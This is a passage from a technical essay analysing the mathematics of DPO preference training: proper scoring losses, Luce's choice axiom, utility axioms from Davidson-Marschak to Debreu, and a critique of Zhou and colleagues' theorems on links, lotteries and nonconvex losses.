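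Kallus assumes that the slope of f falls without limit as u approaches zero, which keeps every optimal probability positive wherever the reference probability is positive. Half the chi-squared divergence lacks this property. In the same example, its optimal policy gives C a probability of 0, and f′ is −0.375 for B and −1 for C. The gap between them is 0.625 instead of 1, because how bad C is can't be recovered from the policy once the probability of C reaches zero.

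### Losses with one response in each term

DPO's margin uses the probabilities of only the two responses in the pair, so developers don't have to sum over every possible response. Which proper losses have similar terms, where ℓᵢ(q) depends only on qᵢ, the probability given to the response that occurred? Statisticians call such losses local.

Theorem 5.1 shows that with three or more possible responses, each term of the loss must be −K₁ log qᵢ + K₂, where K₁ is a positive constant and K₂ is any constant.

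Squared error computed only on the response that occurs is not a proper loss. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the loss is (1 − qᵢ)² when response i occurs, where qᵢ is its stated probability. The expected loss is 0.400 for stating the true probabilities but 0.387 for stating 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032, so the loss rewards exaggeration.

The proof is short if we assume that the terms have derivatives. We minimise Σ pᵢ ℓᵢ(qᵢ) subject to the stated probabilities qᵢ adding up to one. Using a Lagrange multiplier, as in line 2 of the DPO derivation, we find that pᵢ ℓᵢ′(qᵢ) must be the same for every i at the minimum. A proper loss has its minimum at q = p, so pᵢ ℓᵢ′(pᵢ) must be the same for every i, whatever the true probabilities are.

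If we fix the probability of A at 0.5 and divide the other half between B and C in different ways, the quantity for A doesn't change. The quantity for B therefore can't change either as B's probability moves between 0 and 0.5. Fixing A at a smaller value extends the range for B almost to 1. So z × ℓ′(z) is a constant, −K₁, and the only functions with that property are −K₁ log z plus a constant.

With two responses there is no such freedom, because fixing the probability of A also fixes that of B. The condition becomes p ℓ_A′(p) = (1 − p) ℓ_B′(1 − p), and squared error satisfies it, since both sides equal −2p(1 − p). The theorem therefore does not constrain the loss on choices, which always has two outcomes, but it does apply to the penalty.

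Zhou and colleagues trace versions of this result over seven decades, from McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 to José Bernardo in 1979 and Dawid. They say their proof removes several earlier assumptions, including differentiability and the use of the same function for every response. Dawid had already removed the second assumption. He credits the single-function result to Bernardo, then proves that the log loss is still essentially the only option when the function differs between outcomes. His argument uses derivatives, so removing the differentiability assumption extends his result.

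Their statement of the theorem also needs a small correction. It requires the loss to be proper for only one set of true probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the terms (q_A − 0.5)², (q_B − 0.3)² and (q_C − 0.2)² meet that condition, but none of them is a logarithm. The proof uses properness for all true probabilities, and the result holds under that assumption.

### A way round the theorem

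Zhou and colleagues warn that replacing KL can make the reward of one response depend on the probabilities of many others. Their Lemma 5.2 offers a way to avoid this. Start with any proper loss for yes-or-no questions, and treat each possible response as a separate question: will this be the one? If response i occurs, the loss is

ℓ₁(qᵢ) + Σ ℓ₀(qⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The expected loss is the sum, over all responses, of pᵢ ℓ₁(qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ℓ₀(qᵢ). Each term is the expected loss for one yes-or-no question and is lowest when qᵢ = pᵢ, so the sum is lowest when this holds for every response. With squared error, the expected loss is now 0.620 for the true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.664 for the exaggerated ones.

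We can rewrite this loss as ℓ₁(qᵢ) − ℓ₀(qᵢ) plus the sum of ℓ₀ over all responses, including i. The sum depends on the probability of every response, but it is the same whichever response occurs, so it cancels from a difference between two responses just as Z did. This is an example of what Dawid calls a separable Bregman score, in which one part depends on the probability of the outcome that occurred and the rest is common to all outcomes. A penalty built this way keeps DPO's practical advantage, because DPO only needs the differences between terms to be local. The theorem therefore rules out far fewer penalties than it seems to.

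How much a developer gains from this freedom is less clear. If the yes-or-no loss is the log loss, the resulting penalty makes the reward gap depend on log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), instead of the log-probabilities used with KL. In the three-response example, the policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042 implies a reward gap between A and B of 1.00 under KL and 2.01 under this penalty. But a long response from a language model might have a probability of 10^−50. Its log-odds and log-probability then differ by only about 10^−50, so the two penalties are practically the same for such responses.

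Squared error differs from KL, and the result looks unusable. With β = 1, the reward gap between responses A and B becomes twice the difference between their changes in probability. To represent a gap of 1, a policy would have to raise the probability of A from 10^−50 to about 0.5 if B stayed near zero. KL and the other f-divergences avoid this problem because they compare each probability with its reference value as a ratio, so doubling a response's probability counts as the same change whether it started at 0.1 or at 10^−50.

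## From axioms about choices to a utility scale

Nobody can directly observe the single reward or the logistic link that the derivation of DPO assumes, because raters only pick responses. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have looked for conditions on the choice probabilities themselves that guarantee a number u(y) for each response, its utility, and an increasing link function F such that

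p(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

Utility here has the same role as reward in DPO. The strictest conditions make F the logistic curve, while weaker ones do not determine its shape.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce published the best-known condition, his choice axiom, in 1959. It covers choices from sets of any size and requires the ratio between the probabilities of picking A and picking B to stay the same whatever other options are available.

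Suppose a rater who sees A, B and C together picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. She picks A twice as often as B, so under the axiom she must pick A over B two thirds of the time when C is removed (odds of 2 to 1). Similarly, she must pick B over C 75% of the time (3 to 1) and A over C 86% of the time (6 to 1). The odds of A over C are the product of the other two odds, 2 × 3 = 6, and the axiom implies the same relationship for any three responses.

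We can therefore use one response, say C, as a standard and define the strength of each response as its odds of being picked over C. Here A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1. The probability of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the available responses. Decision Science News, in an account of Luce's career, calls this the ratio rule. For A against B it gives 6/(6 + 3), or two thirds. If utility is the logarithm of strength, the ratio rule for two responses is the Bradley-Terry formula.

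The requirement that other options not change the ratio is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is easy to doubt. If a rater picks a long answer and a short answer equally often, and we add a light paraphrase of the short one that she likes just as much, the axiom predicts that the long answer's share will fall from a half to a third. It seems more likely that the two short answers would split their half between them. This objection doesn't affect the data that DPO uses, because preference pairs never offer three responses at once. For pairs, the axiom requires only that odds multiply, so the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C.

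### Random utility

The logistic curve also follows from a model of noisy judgments. Each time a rater compares A with B, her impression of A is u(A) plus a random error, her impression of B is u(B) plus an independent error, and she picks the response with the higher impression. The usual choice for the errors is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an error below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

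Write z for u(A) − u(B). A wins if B's error is less than z plus A's error. Averaging that chance over all possible values t of A's error, and then substituting s = exp(−t), gives

p(A over B) = ∫ exp(−e^(−t−z)) × e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t)) dt

= ∫ exp(−s(1 + e^(−z))) ds = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where t runs over all real numbers and s from zero to infinity.

Economists know the version for larger sets as the multinomial logit. *Probabilising the consumer* recounts that Daniel McFadden devised it in the 1970s, after several economists had tried in the 1950s to describe consumers whose choices are partly random. If the errors are normal, the curve is Thurstone's instead. Choices between pairs can't identify the Gumbel distribution, because other error distributions give exactly the same logistic curve. Only choices among three or more options can distinguish these distributions. This route therefore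 replaces an assumption about the curve with one about errors that nobody can observe.

Truong's lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, list the main assumptions of such models as a utility that determines choices, a parametric form for the noise, and a finite set of options. Assuming a finite set of options causes most of the difficulties once we stop assuming a particular curve.

### Leaving the curve open

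For much of the twentieth century, economists held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, contrast this view with that of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who thought choices could also reveal differences in utility. He relied partly on how often people choose one option over another. If a rater picks A over B 90% of the time but C over D only 60% of the time, it is natural to infer that the difference in utility is larger between A and B.

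Psychologists had long measured sensations in a similar way. *Basic measurement theory* gives the example of a listener who judges whether the difference in pitch between two sounds exceeds the difference between two others. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, define a utility function for choices along these lines. It must satisfy

p(A over B) ≥ p(C over D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D).

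Given such a function, we can plot each choice probability against the difference in utility and draw an increasing curve F through the points.

The definition fails when people always make the same choice. People always prefer six cents to five and always prefer a large sum to nothing, so the definition would make the two utility gaps equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They therefore assume that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. A rater who never picks gibberish over a real answer violates this assumption.

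Monotonicity is the central condition that choice probabilities must meet to allow a utility function. Suppose a rater picks response A over B 70% of the time and B over C 65% of the time. Among three other responses, she picks P over Q and Q over R 60% of the time each. Because 70% and 65% both exceed 60%, monotonicity requires her to pick A over C at least as often as P over R. Under the stronger assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, she picks A over C 81% of the time and P over R 69% of the time.

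Davidson and Marschak show that, for three responses, a utility function exists exactly when the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a rater picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, she must pick A over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices. No Bradley-Terry model fits the raters from the DPO derivation with choice probabilities of 73%, 73% and 80%, but they meet this condition. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit their choices, with F(1) = 0.73 and F(2) = 0.80.

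### Why a finite set of responses is not enough

With four responses, monotonicity no longer guarantees a utility scale. The invented example in the table shows how often a rater picks the response on the left over the one at the top.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| B | | 65% | 75% |
| C | | | 55% |

No two trios in this table violate monotonicity, even if we allow a response to appear more than once. But no utilities fit the table. The rater picks A over B more often than C over D, so u(A) − u(B) must be larger than u(C) − u(D). Adding u(B) − u(C) to both sides makes u(A) − u(C) larger than u(B) − u(D). She should then pick A over C more often than B over D, but she does the opposite.

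Davidson and Marschak's quadruple condition excludes this table directly. It requires that if p(A over B) ≥ p(C over D), then p(A over C) ≥ p(B over D). But the condition is too weak to guarantee a utility scale for finite sets in general. If we know how many responses there are, we can write an inequality for every comparison of gaps and check whether the system has a solution. Davidson and Marschak knew of no suitable axioms for a finite set of unknown size, and they report a conjecture by Dana Scott and Suppes that none exist under natural restrictions on the form of the axioms.

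The usual remedy is to assume many more responses. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, relies on a condition now known as solvability, which Davidson and Marschak summarise. If raters pick B over A 30% of the time and C over A 70% of the time, then for every probability in between, there must be a response they pick over A with that probability. Together with the quadruple condition and a continuity assumption, this guarantees a utility scale that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Solvability works because it lets us mark off equal steps between responses and compare any two gaps by counting steps. In a richer set containing the four responses above, monotonicity would have to fail somewhere.

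Doignon and Falmagne (1974), in *Difference measurement and simple scalability with restricted solvability*, developed a related theory. In a 1989 textbook, David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky gave a simpler version that also covers people who sometimes decline to choose. They kept solvability as an axiom, although Suppes, according to Baccelli and Mongin, complained that other theories assumed unrealistically large sets of options, and preferred finite sets where possible.

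There are too few possible responses to satisfy Debreu's condition. There are uncountably many probabilities between 30% and 70%, but all possible texts can be put in a numbered list, even with no limit on length. With a limit, there are only finitely many texts.

### Lotteries between two responses

Zhou and colleagues consider solvability hard to motivate for preference training, and replace it with lotteries, drawing on work by the economist Mark Machina. A lottery shows the rater response A with probability α and response B with probability 1 − α. She sees only the response that was drawn, so her chance of picking the lottery over a response C is an average:

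p(lottery over C) = α × p(A over C) + (1 − α) × p(B over C).

They call this property expandability. If the rater picks A over C 70% of the time and B over C 30% of the time, a lottery that shows A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise beats C 60% of the time. Changing the lottery's weights gives any other probability between 30% and 70% without requiring a new response. The idea also suits preference data, where the responses raters compare are usually random draws already.

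Zhou and colleagues then impose conditions on the lotteries. Three of these conditions form what they call a local choice structure. They govern abstention, where the rater declines to choose, and must hold for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Below, "prefers" means "picks at least half the time".

Under the first condition, bearability, a rater never abstains between two copies of the same lottery, so she picks each copy half the time.

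The second condition applies when a rater never abstains between X and Y or between X and Z, and either prefers X to both or prefers both to X. It requires that she also never abstain between Y and Z. For example, a rater who can always say that one proof is clearer than each of two others should be able to compare those two. The condition doesn't determine whether she prefers Y or Z.

The third axiom requires that if the rater prefers X to Y, a chain of lotteries leads from X to Y in which she prefers each lottery to the next and never abstains between neighbours. She may sometimes abstain between a terse answer and a long essay, while usually picking the terse one, as long as such a chain of intermediate options connects them.

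The last condition is monotonicity. It applies the condition described above to lotteries and adds that the rater never abstains on the last comparison of the second trio. It needs to hold for only one value of α. Choice probabilities that meet all these conditions have a KLST* structure. The letters are the initials of the 1989 textbook's authors, and the star stands for the lotteries.

By Theorem 4.2, every KLST* structure has a utility u and a strictly increasing function F such that p(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)) and F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. To prove this, Zhou and colleagues first show that the conditions on lotteries also hold for single responses, since a lottery between a response and itself is just that response. They then use lotteries with varying weights to prove solvability, and apply the theorem from the 1989 textbook.

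### Abstention and ties

For two responses whose utilities differ by z, F(z) is the probability that the rater picks the better one, and F(−z) is the probability that she picks the worse one. If these add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that she abstains. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with F(1) = 0.7, F(−1) = 0.3, F(2) = 0.8 and F(−2) = 0.1. The rater always chooses between A and B and between B and C, but abstains 10% of the time between A and C. These figures satisfy all the conditions as long as we apply the conditions only to single responses.

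This is an unusual account of abstention. Bearability makes F(0) equal to 0.5, so a rater never abstains between two equally good responses, however different they are. By the chain condition, any gap on which she sometimes abstains is made up of smaller gaps on which she never does. She therefore abstains only when one response is much better than the other, and even then less than half the time.

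Ties, by contrast, become less common as the difference in utility grows. One version of DPO with ties, which Zhou and colleagues cite, builds on a 1967 model by the statisticians Rao and Kupper. It subtracts a positive constant from the difference in utility before applying the logistic function. With a constant of 1, a rater picks each of two equally good responses 27% of the time and declares a tie 46% of the time. If the utilities differ by 3, she declares a tie only 10% of the time. This model satisfies F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1 but violates bearability.

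Economists often model refusals with an outside option, a third alternative with its own utility. The chance of refusal then depends on how good the responses are, as well as on the difference between them. If the outside option has utility 0 and choices follow Luce's ratio rule, a rater refuses two responses of utility 2 about 6% of the time and two responses of utility −2 about 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues distinguish rejecting both responses from abstaining in their model, which they interpret as an inability to compare the two.

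However, imposing the conditions on lotteries rules out abstention altogether. The earlier rater, for example, abstains 10% of the time between A and C. If a lottery shows A with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, she never abstains between the lottery and B, and picks the lottery 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. She also prefers A to B without abstaining, so the second condition requires that she never abstain between A and the lottery. She violates this condition because the lottery shows C a quarter of the time, and she then abstains 10% of the time.

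The same argument works for any three responses. If a rater never abstains between A and B or between B and C, she can't abstain between A and C either. On the scale given by Theorem 4.2, she picks the better of any two responses at least half the time, so the chain condition links them and we can apply the argument along the chain. She therefore never abstains on any pair, and F(z) + F(−z) equals 1 for every difference z between responses. A lottery that shows A with probability 0.99 leads to the same contradiction, so it doesn't help that weights near 0 and near 1 would be enough for the proof, as Zhou and colleagues mention.

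### Does the Bradley-Terry model satisfy the axioms?

Zhou and colleagues present the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of their framework without abstention. The model has the form given in Theorem 4.2, with F the logistic function, and the three local conditions hold trivially when nobody abstains, so only monotonicity remains to be checked.

If A, B and C have utilities of 3, 0 and −3, then under the Bradley-Terry model raters pick C over B and B over A 4.7% of the time each, and C over A 0.25% of the time. A/C denotes a lottery that shows A or C with equal probability. The first trio is C, A/C and B, and the second is C/B, A/B and B/A.

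| Comparison | First trio | Second trio | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 0.251 | 0.149 | Premise holds |
| Second over third | 0.500 | 0.500 | Premise holds |
| First over third | 0.047 | 0.149 | Conclusion fails |

The entry 0.251 is the average of 0.0025 (C against A) and 0.5 (C against itself). The other entries are averages of the same kind. The conclusion holds only if 0.047 is at least 0.149, so the Bradley-Terry model violates monotonicity for 50–50 lotteries.

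The definition asks for only one value of α, but the construction fails for every α between 0 and 1. If each lottery shows its first-named response with probability α, the second row of the table still has two equal entries. The first row favours the first trio by 0.408 × α(1 − α), and the last row goes against it by the same amount. The failure does not depend on extreme utilities either. With the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 from the DPO example, the conclusion would require 0.269 to be at least 0.289, which is false.

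The cause is the averaging. If a lottery had a place on the utility scale, its chances against other responses would follow the same curve as those of a single response with that utility. Raters pick A/C over B half the time, which would put the lottery at 0, next to B. But they pick A/C over A 25% of the time and B over A only 5% of the time. The average of two logistic curves centred on different points is flatter than a logistic curve, and shifting a curve doesn't make it flatter. (The same kind of averaging occurs when a dataset pools raters with different rewards.)

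This problem doesn't arise if F is a straight line, because the average of two parallel lines is another parallel line. With F(z) = 0.5 + 0.05z, for example, all the entries in the first and last rows become 0.35, and monotonicity holds.

In fact, if nobody abstains, a straight line is the only link that allows a scale for even lotteries as well as single responses. The probability of picking A over A/B is the same as that of picking A/B over B, so the lottery must lie halfway between A and B. The same goes for the other lotteries. The gap between A/B and B/C is therefore half the gap between A and C, and so is the gap between A and A/C. Equal gaps require equal probabilities:

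¼ × (p(A over B) + p(A over C) + ½ + p(B over C)) = ½ × (½ + p(A over C)).

This simplifies to

p(A over C) = p(A over B) + p(B over C) − ½.

Under a straight-line link, raters who pick A over B and B over C 73% of the time would have to pick A over C 96% of the time, compared with 88% under the Bradley-Terry model. If they also picked C over D 73% of the time, they would have to pick A over D 119% of the time, which is impossible, so a straight-line link can describe only a limited range of quality. Zhou and colleagues include one among their examples, paired with squared error and cut off at 0 and 1.

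### Requiring the axioms only for the responses

A defender of the framework could reply that lotteries are only a technical device. DPO needs a utility for each response, and nobody trains on lotteries, so perhaps the conditions should apply only to responses. With that restriction, the Bradley-Terry model satisfies monotonicity because its odds multiply, and abstention becomes possible again.

We still need to establish solvability. The four-response table meets every condition for single responses, and lotteries between those responses give every intermediate probability, but no utilities fit the table. The published proof doesn't solve this problem, because it takes monotonicity from the single responses and solvability from the lotteries, whereas the textbook theorem needs both to hold for the same set of options. If we add the lotteries to that set, the link has to be a straight line.

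One solution is to assume that there are enough responses to approximate a continuum. Davidson and Marschak made a comparable assumption about bets for small sums of money, where an experimenter can change a prize by a cent. A great many texts are possible, but there is no similar way to adjust a text until raters pick it over another exactly 60% of the time. If a dataset has only a few responses per prompt, we can't use it to confirm the assumption.

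Another option is to change how lotteries work. In Davidson and Marschak's theory, a person chooses a bet before learning its outcome, and an even bet has the average utility of its two prizes. The lottery A/C would then have utility 0, and raters would pick it over C 95% of the time, instead of 75% under the averaging formula. The Bradley-Terry model would then pass the three-response test, because the entries in the first and last rows of the table would all become 0.047. If the utility of a bet with other weights is also the weighted average of its prizes' utilities, such bets fill every gap in utility between the responses, which gives solvability.

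This requires a new assumption about how raters value gambles between texts, which ordinary preference data can't test because they contain no such gambles. Experiments with gambles need care even when the prizes are money. Baccelli and Mongin describe an earlier study in which people seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails, so the experimenters switched to dice marked with nonsense syllables. Davidson and Marschak used similar dice when they asked 17 students to make 319 choices each.

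Luce's axiom avoids the problem for DPO itself. Because it fixes the curve in advance, we can read each response's utility directly from its odds against a standard response, and this works as well for three responses as for a continuum. However, the axiom requires odds to multiply exactly, which is a much stronger assumption about raters than monotonicity. The weaker axioms are meant to relax that assumption, but they need a further one to guarantee a utility scale for a finite set of responses.

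## Can any loss be paired with any model of choice?

Zhou and colleagues argue that developers don't need a different loss when raters' choices don't follow the logistic curve. Their main result, Theorem 4.3, connects any increasing loss curve to any increasing link function through a strictly proper loss. They conclude that developers can ignore the choice model and that the loss need not be convex. The theorem is sound, but it does not fully support the first conclusion.

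In this section, β is 1 and ψ is an increasing function. The loss on a preference pair with margin Δ is ψ(−Δ), so it falls as the margin grows. For DPO, ψ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)).

### Constructing the other half of a loss

When an event is assigned probability q, the loss is ℓ₁(q) if the event happens and ℓ₀(q) if it doesn't. The theorem gives, for any ψ and any link F, a strictly proper loss for which ψ(z) = ℓ₀(F(z)).

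This requirement determines the first half. To find ℓ₀(q), we look up the margin at which the link gives probability q, and read off the height of ψ there. (The proof assumes that such a margin exists for every q, so the link must cover the whole range from 0 to 1.)

Properness then determines the second half, apart from a constant. If the true probability is p, the expected loss must have zero slope at q = p, which gives

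ℓ₁′(q) = −((1 − q)/q) × ℓ₀′(q).

With this choice, the slope of the expected loss at any q is ℓ₀′(q) × (q − p)/q. Since ℓ₀ is increasing, the slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is at p. Zhou and colleagues also give an integral formula for ℓ₁ that works when ℓ₀ has no derivative.

The relationship between the two halves was already known. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2009) present it as a basic fact about proper losses and credit it to Shuford and colleagues. Theorem 4.3 applies it to preference training, where developers usually choose a curve first and look for a justification afterwards.

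We can apply the construction to the exponential loss, ψ(z) = exp(z), and the logistic link. The margin that corresponds to q is log(q/(1 − q)), so ℓ₀(q) = q/(1 − q). The formula gives ℓ₁′(q) = −1/(q(1 − q)), so ℓ₁(q) = −log(q/(1 − q)). In terms of the margin z, the loss is exp(z) if the event doesn't happen and −z if it does.

Suppose the event is that raters pick A over B, which they do 80% of the time. The expected loss is −0.8z + 0.2 exp(z). It is lowest at z = log 4, or 1.386, which the logistic link converts back to 80%.

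### When the loss and the link match

Theorem 4.4 covers the special case where the link comes from the loss itself. The difference between the loss's two halves, H(q) = ℓ₀(q) − ℓ₁(q), is increasing for any strictly proper loss, so its inverse can serve as a link. Corollary 4.5 uses this inverse as the link, a choice Zhou and colleagues call a canonical connection.

The loss curve then has a simple form. With φ(q) again standing for minus the expected loss of an accurate forecast, the curve is

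ψ(z) = the largest value of qz − φ(q) over all q,

which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of φ. For the log loss, H(q) is log(q/(1 − q)), its inverse is the logistic function, and ψ(z) is log(1 + exp(z)). These are DPO's link and loss.

For squared error, H(q) = q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1. The matching link is the straight line (1 + z)/2 for z between −1 and 1, and the loss on a pair is (1 − Δ)²/4.

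In a matched pair, the slope of ψ at z is the link F(z). Links are increasing functions, so ψ is always convex. This is why machine-learning researchers tend to associate proper losses with convex curves.

DPO is a narrow special case of Zhou and colleagues' framework. Its loss and link match, its loss is symmetric (ℓ₀(q) = ℓ₁(1 − q)), and it uses the log loss for both the KL penalty and the choices. Their theorems still hold if a developer drops any of these restrictions. They call the arrangement a composite connection when the loss and link don't match.

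### The link that a loss implies

Preference pairs list the chosen response first, so if Δ is the margin of A over B, the training loss is ψ(−Δ) when A wins and ψ(Δ) when B wins. Both losses come from ℓ₀. Training never uses ℓ₁, although properness depends on both ℓ₀ and ℓ₁.

If raters pick A over B with probability p, the expected loss is p ψ(−Δ) + (1 − p) ψ(Δ). At a finite minimum its slope is zero, so

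p/(1 − p) = ψ′(Δ)/ψ′(−Δ).

The right-hand side contains no link function, so the loss curve alone determines which margin corresponds to each choice probability. This mapping is a link. The table gives the link for four losses and the margin each loss produces when raters pick A 80% of the time. The last column converts that margin to a probability with the logistic function σ.

| Loss on a pair | Implied link | Best margin for 80% | Logistic reading |
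|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + exp(−Δ)), used in DPO | σ(Δ) | 1.386 | 80% |
| exp(−Δ) | σ(2Δ) | 0.693 | 67% |
| (1 − Δ)² | (1 + Δ)/2 | 0.600 | 65% |
| σ(−Δ)² | σ(Δ) | 1.386 | 80% |

So a developer who trains with the exponential loss and believes that raters follow a logistic link with β = 1 will get the wrong probability, even with unlimited data and a perfect model. The proper loss that Theorem 4.3 constructs for this combination would give the right one. The exponential loss differs from it only when A wins, where it uses exp(−Δ) instead of −Δ.

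The constructed ℓ₁ is the mirror image of ℓ₀ only for the link in the table. For the exponential loss and σ(2Δ), the construction gives ℓ₀(q) = √(q/(1 − q)) and ℓ₁(q) = √((1 − q)/q). Reid and Williamson list this pair, multiplied by two, as the boosting loss. Because this pair is symmetric, using ℓ₀ for both outcomes makes no difference.

A developer who wants the exponential loss with an unscaled logistic link could order the two responses in a way that doesn't depend on which one won. The loss would be −z when the first response wins and exp(z) when the second does, where z is the margin of the first over the second. If the order is random, the average loss on a pair is half of exp(−Δ) − Δ, where Δ is the margin of the chosen response. This average can be used as the loss in ordinary training, where the chosen response always comes first, and its best margin for an 80% preference is 1.386.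 However, the extra −Δ term means it is no longer the exponential loss.

Reid and Williamson prove that a symmetric proper loss is determined by one of its two parts on half the range of probabilities. In preference training with a fixed symmetric link, the developer can therefore choose the curve for pairs the policy ranks correctly, and this choice and the link determine the curve for pairs it ranks incorrectly. For example, if the loss is exp(−Δ) for positive margins and the link is logistic, the loss for negative margins must be the straight line 1 − Δ.

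### When the wrong link changes the policy

The mismatch between the exponential loss and the logistic link is mild, because the implied link σ(2Δ) is still logistic. Switching to the exponential loss has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β in DPO. Developers have to choose β anyway, so they could halve it to compensate.

Other mismatches can't be fixed this way. In experiments on unknown links, Kallus simulates raters whose choice probability is

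½ σ(4(u − s)) + ½ σ(4(u + s)),

where u is the difference in reward. When s is zero this is an ordinary logistic link. When s is 1.5, it is as if something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses, pushed each comparison strongly in one direction or the other at random.

Suppose A, B and C have rewards 3, 2 and 0. With s = 1.5, raters pick A over B 56% of the time, B over C 94% and A over C 99.9%. If each pair is equally common, the best DPO fit has a margin of 0.34 between A and B and 3.31 between B and C. The second margin is nearly ten times the first, although the reward gap is only twice as large. Changing β would not change this ratio, because it scales both margins equally.

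DPO's best margin for a single pair is the log-odds of the raters' choice, a standard result that *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* states as Lemma 1. In the example, the log-odds are 0.24 for A over B, 2.76 for B over C and 6.69 for A over C. A policy's margin for A over C must equal the sum of the other two, but here that sum is 3.00, so no policy can match all three. The paper calls this discrepancy triangle-curl, averages its square over many trios of responses, and proves that a larger model can't remove it. These raters' choices still follow from a single reward and an increasing link, so a loss that implied the right link would recover the rewards exactly.

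The problem would be hard to detect from the training loss. In this example, DPO's average loss is only about 0.01 above the lowest value that any prediction could achieve. The order of the responses is also right, so checking only which response the policy favours would not reveal the problem.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhou and colleagues write that the choice model's "straitjacket literally vanishes", and that "for all related human choice models, everything works properly". Some of this follows from their results. For any ψ and any suitable link, some strictly proper loss has ψ as one of its halves under that link. The term that DPO cancels still cancels, and a developer can train the model without specifying a link.

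Two developers who use the same ψ and the same data will train the same policy, whatever they believe about raters. If one assumes the logistic curve and the other Thurstone's normal curve, they will infer different choice probabilities from the same margin, and they can't both be right. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that training on ψ alone recovers the probabilities under whichever link a developer assumes.

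I think the more useful lesson is that choosing a loss for chosen-first pairs also chooses a link, if the loss curve gives one at all. That link can be found from the slopes of the curve. If it describes the raters badly, it doesn't help that a proper loss exists for some other link, because the training never uses that loss.

A symmetric loss with a symmetric link avoids the difficulty, whether or not they match in the sense of Corollary 4.5. For example, the squared error and logistic link in the last row of the table don't match, but training still recovers the 80%. So developers have many losses to choose from for any given link.

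### Losses that are not convex

Zhou and colleagues' other conclusion is sounder. They find it surprising that Theorem 4.3 requires ψ only to be increasing, because proper losses for real-valued predictions have usually been convex. But researchers had already studied nonconvex proper losses. Reid and Williamson give an exact condition for convexity that depends on the loss and the link together, and *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) restates it as a pair of inequalities that must hold at every probability.

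Squared error with a logistic link fails this condition. Its loss on a pair, σ(−Δ)², is convex only when the policy gives the rater's choice a probability above one third. Below that, the loss flattens out towards 1.

This changes which pairs influence training. At a margin of −5, the slope of DPO's loss has magnitude 0.99, close to its maximum, while that of σ(−Δ)² has magnitude only 0.013. If the label is a mistake, ignoring the pair helps, and Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to labels flipped at random. But if the label is right and the policy is badly wrong, the non-convex loss will be slow to correct it.

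If ψ is strictly convex, the implied choice probability always increases with the margin, as a link should. As the margin grows, ψ′(Δ) rises and ψ′(−Δ) falls, so their ratio rises. Without convexity, the probability may or may not increase with the margin. It does for σ(−Δ)², but not for the loss that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### The experiment with a bounded exponential loss

Their loss starts from exp(−Δ), whose slope grows without limit as a pair becomes more badly misranked. To prevent this, they bend the curve below a margin that depends on a constant a:

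loss = exp(−Δ) if Δ ≥ log(2/a),

loss = a − (a²/4) × exp(Δ) if Δ < log(2/a).

The two pieces meet with the same height and slope. The loss never exceeds a, and its slope never exceeds a/2 in size. As a increases, the bend moves further to the left and the loss approaches the exponential loss. (The main text of the paper has a going to minus infinity, which is a sign error.)

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on only 1,600 pairs from the preference dataset UltraFeedback (200 steps of eight pairs each). They compared its answers on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 with those of a model trained on the exponential loss, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The win rates below are averages over two runs. The third column comes from our calculation of the best margin.

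| a | Margin where the curve bends | Best margin is infinite above | Win rate against exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.61 | 96% | 44.6% |
| 6 | −1.10 | 90% | 54.5% |
| 3 | −0.41 | 69% | 53.0% |

For margins up to log(a/2), the ratio of slopes is exp(2Δ), as it is for the exponential loss. Beyond that point both slopes shrink at the same rate, so the ratio stays at a²/4. If the odds of the raters' choice are higher than a²/4, no finite margin minimizes the expected loss, because widening the margin always reduces it.

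With a = 3, this happens whenever more than 69% of raters agree. If they pick A over B 80% of the time, the expected loss is 1 at a margin of zero and 0.83 at a margin of 0.41. At larger margins it equals 0.6 + 0.35 × exp(−Δ), which keeps falling as the margin grows. The ideal policy would never answer B, and it would treat an 80% preference the same as a 99% one. Absolute error has the same defect. The theorem still gives a strictly proper loss with this curve as one half, but training on the curve alone is not strictly proper.

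Such a short training run won't get near an infinite margin, so we can't tell from the win rates how much this matters. They are also hard to interpret because the loss with a = 10 has the win rate furthest from 50%, even though it is the closest of the three to the exponential loss. It differs from the exponential loss only on pairs that the policy has moved in the wrong direction by a factor of more than five. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling prompts alone gives a single run a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. That is probably too small to explain a win rate of 44.6%, but differences between training runs could add much more variation, and two runs aren't enough to measure them.

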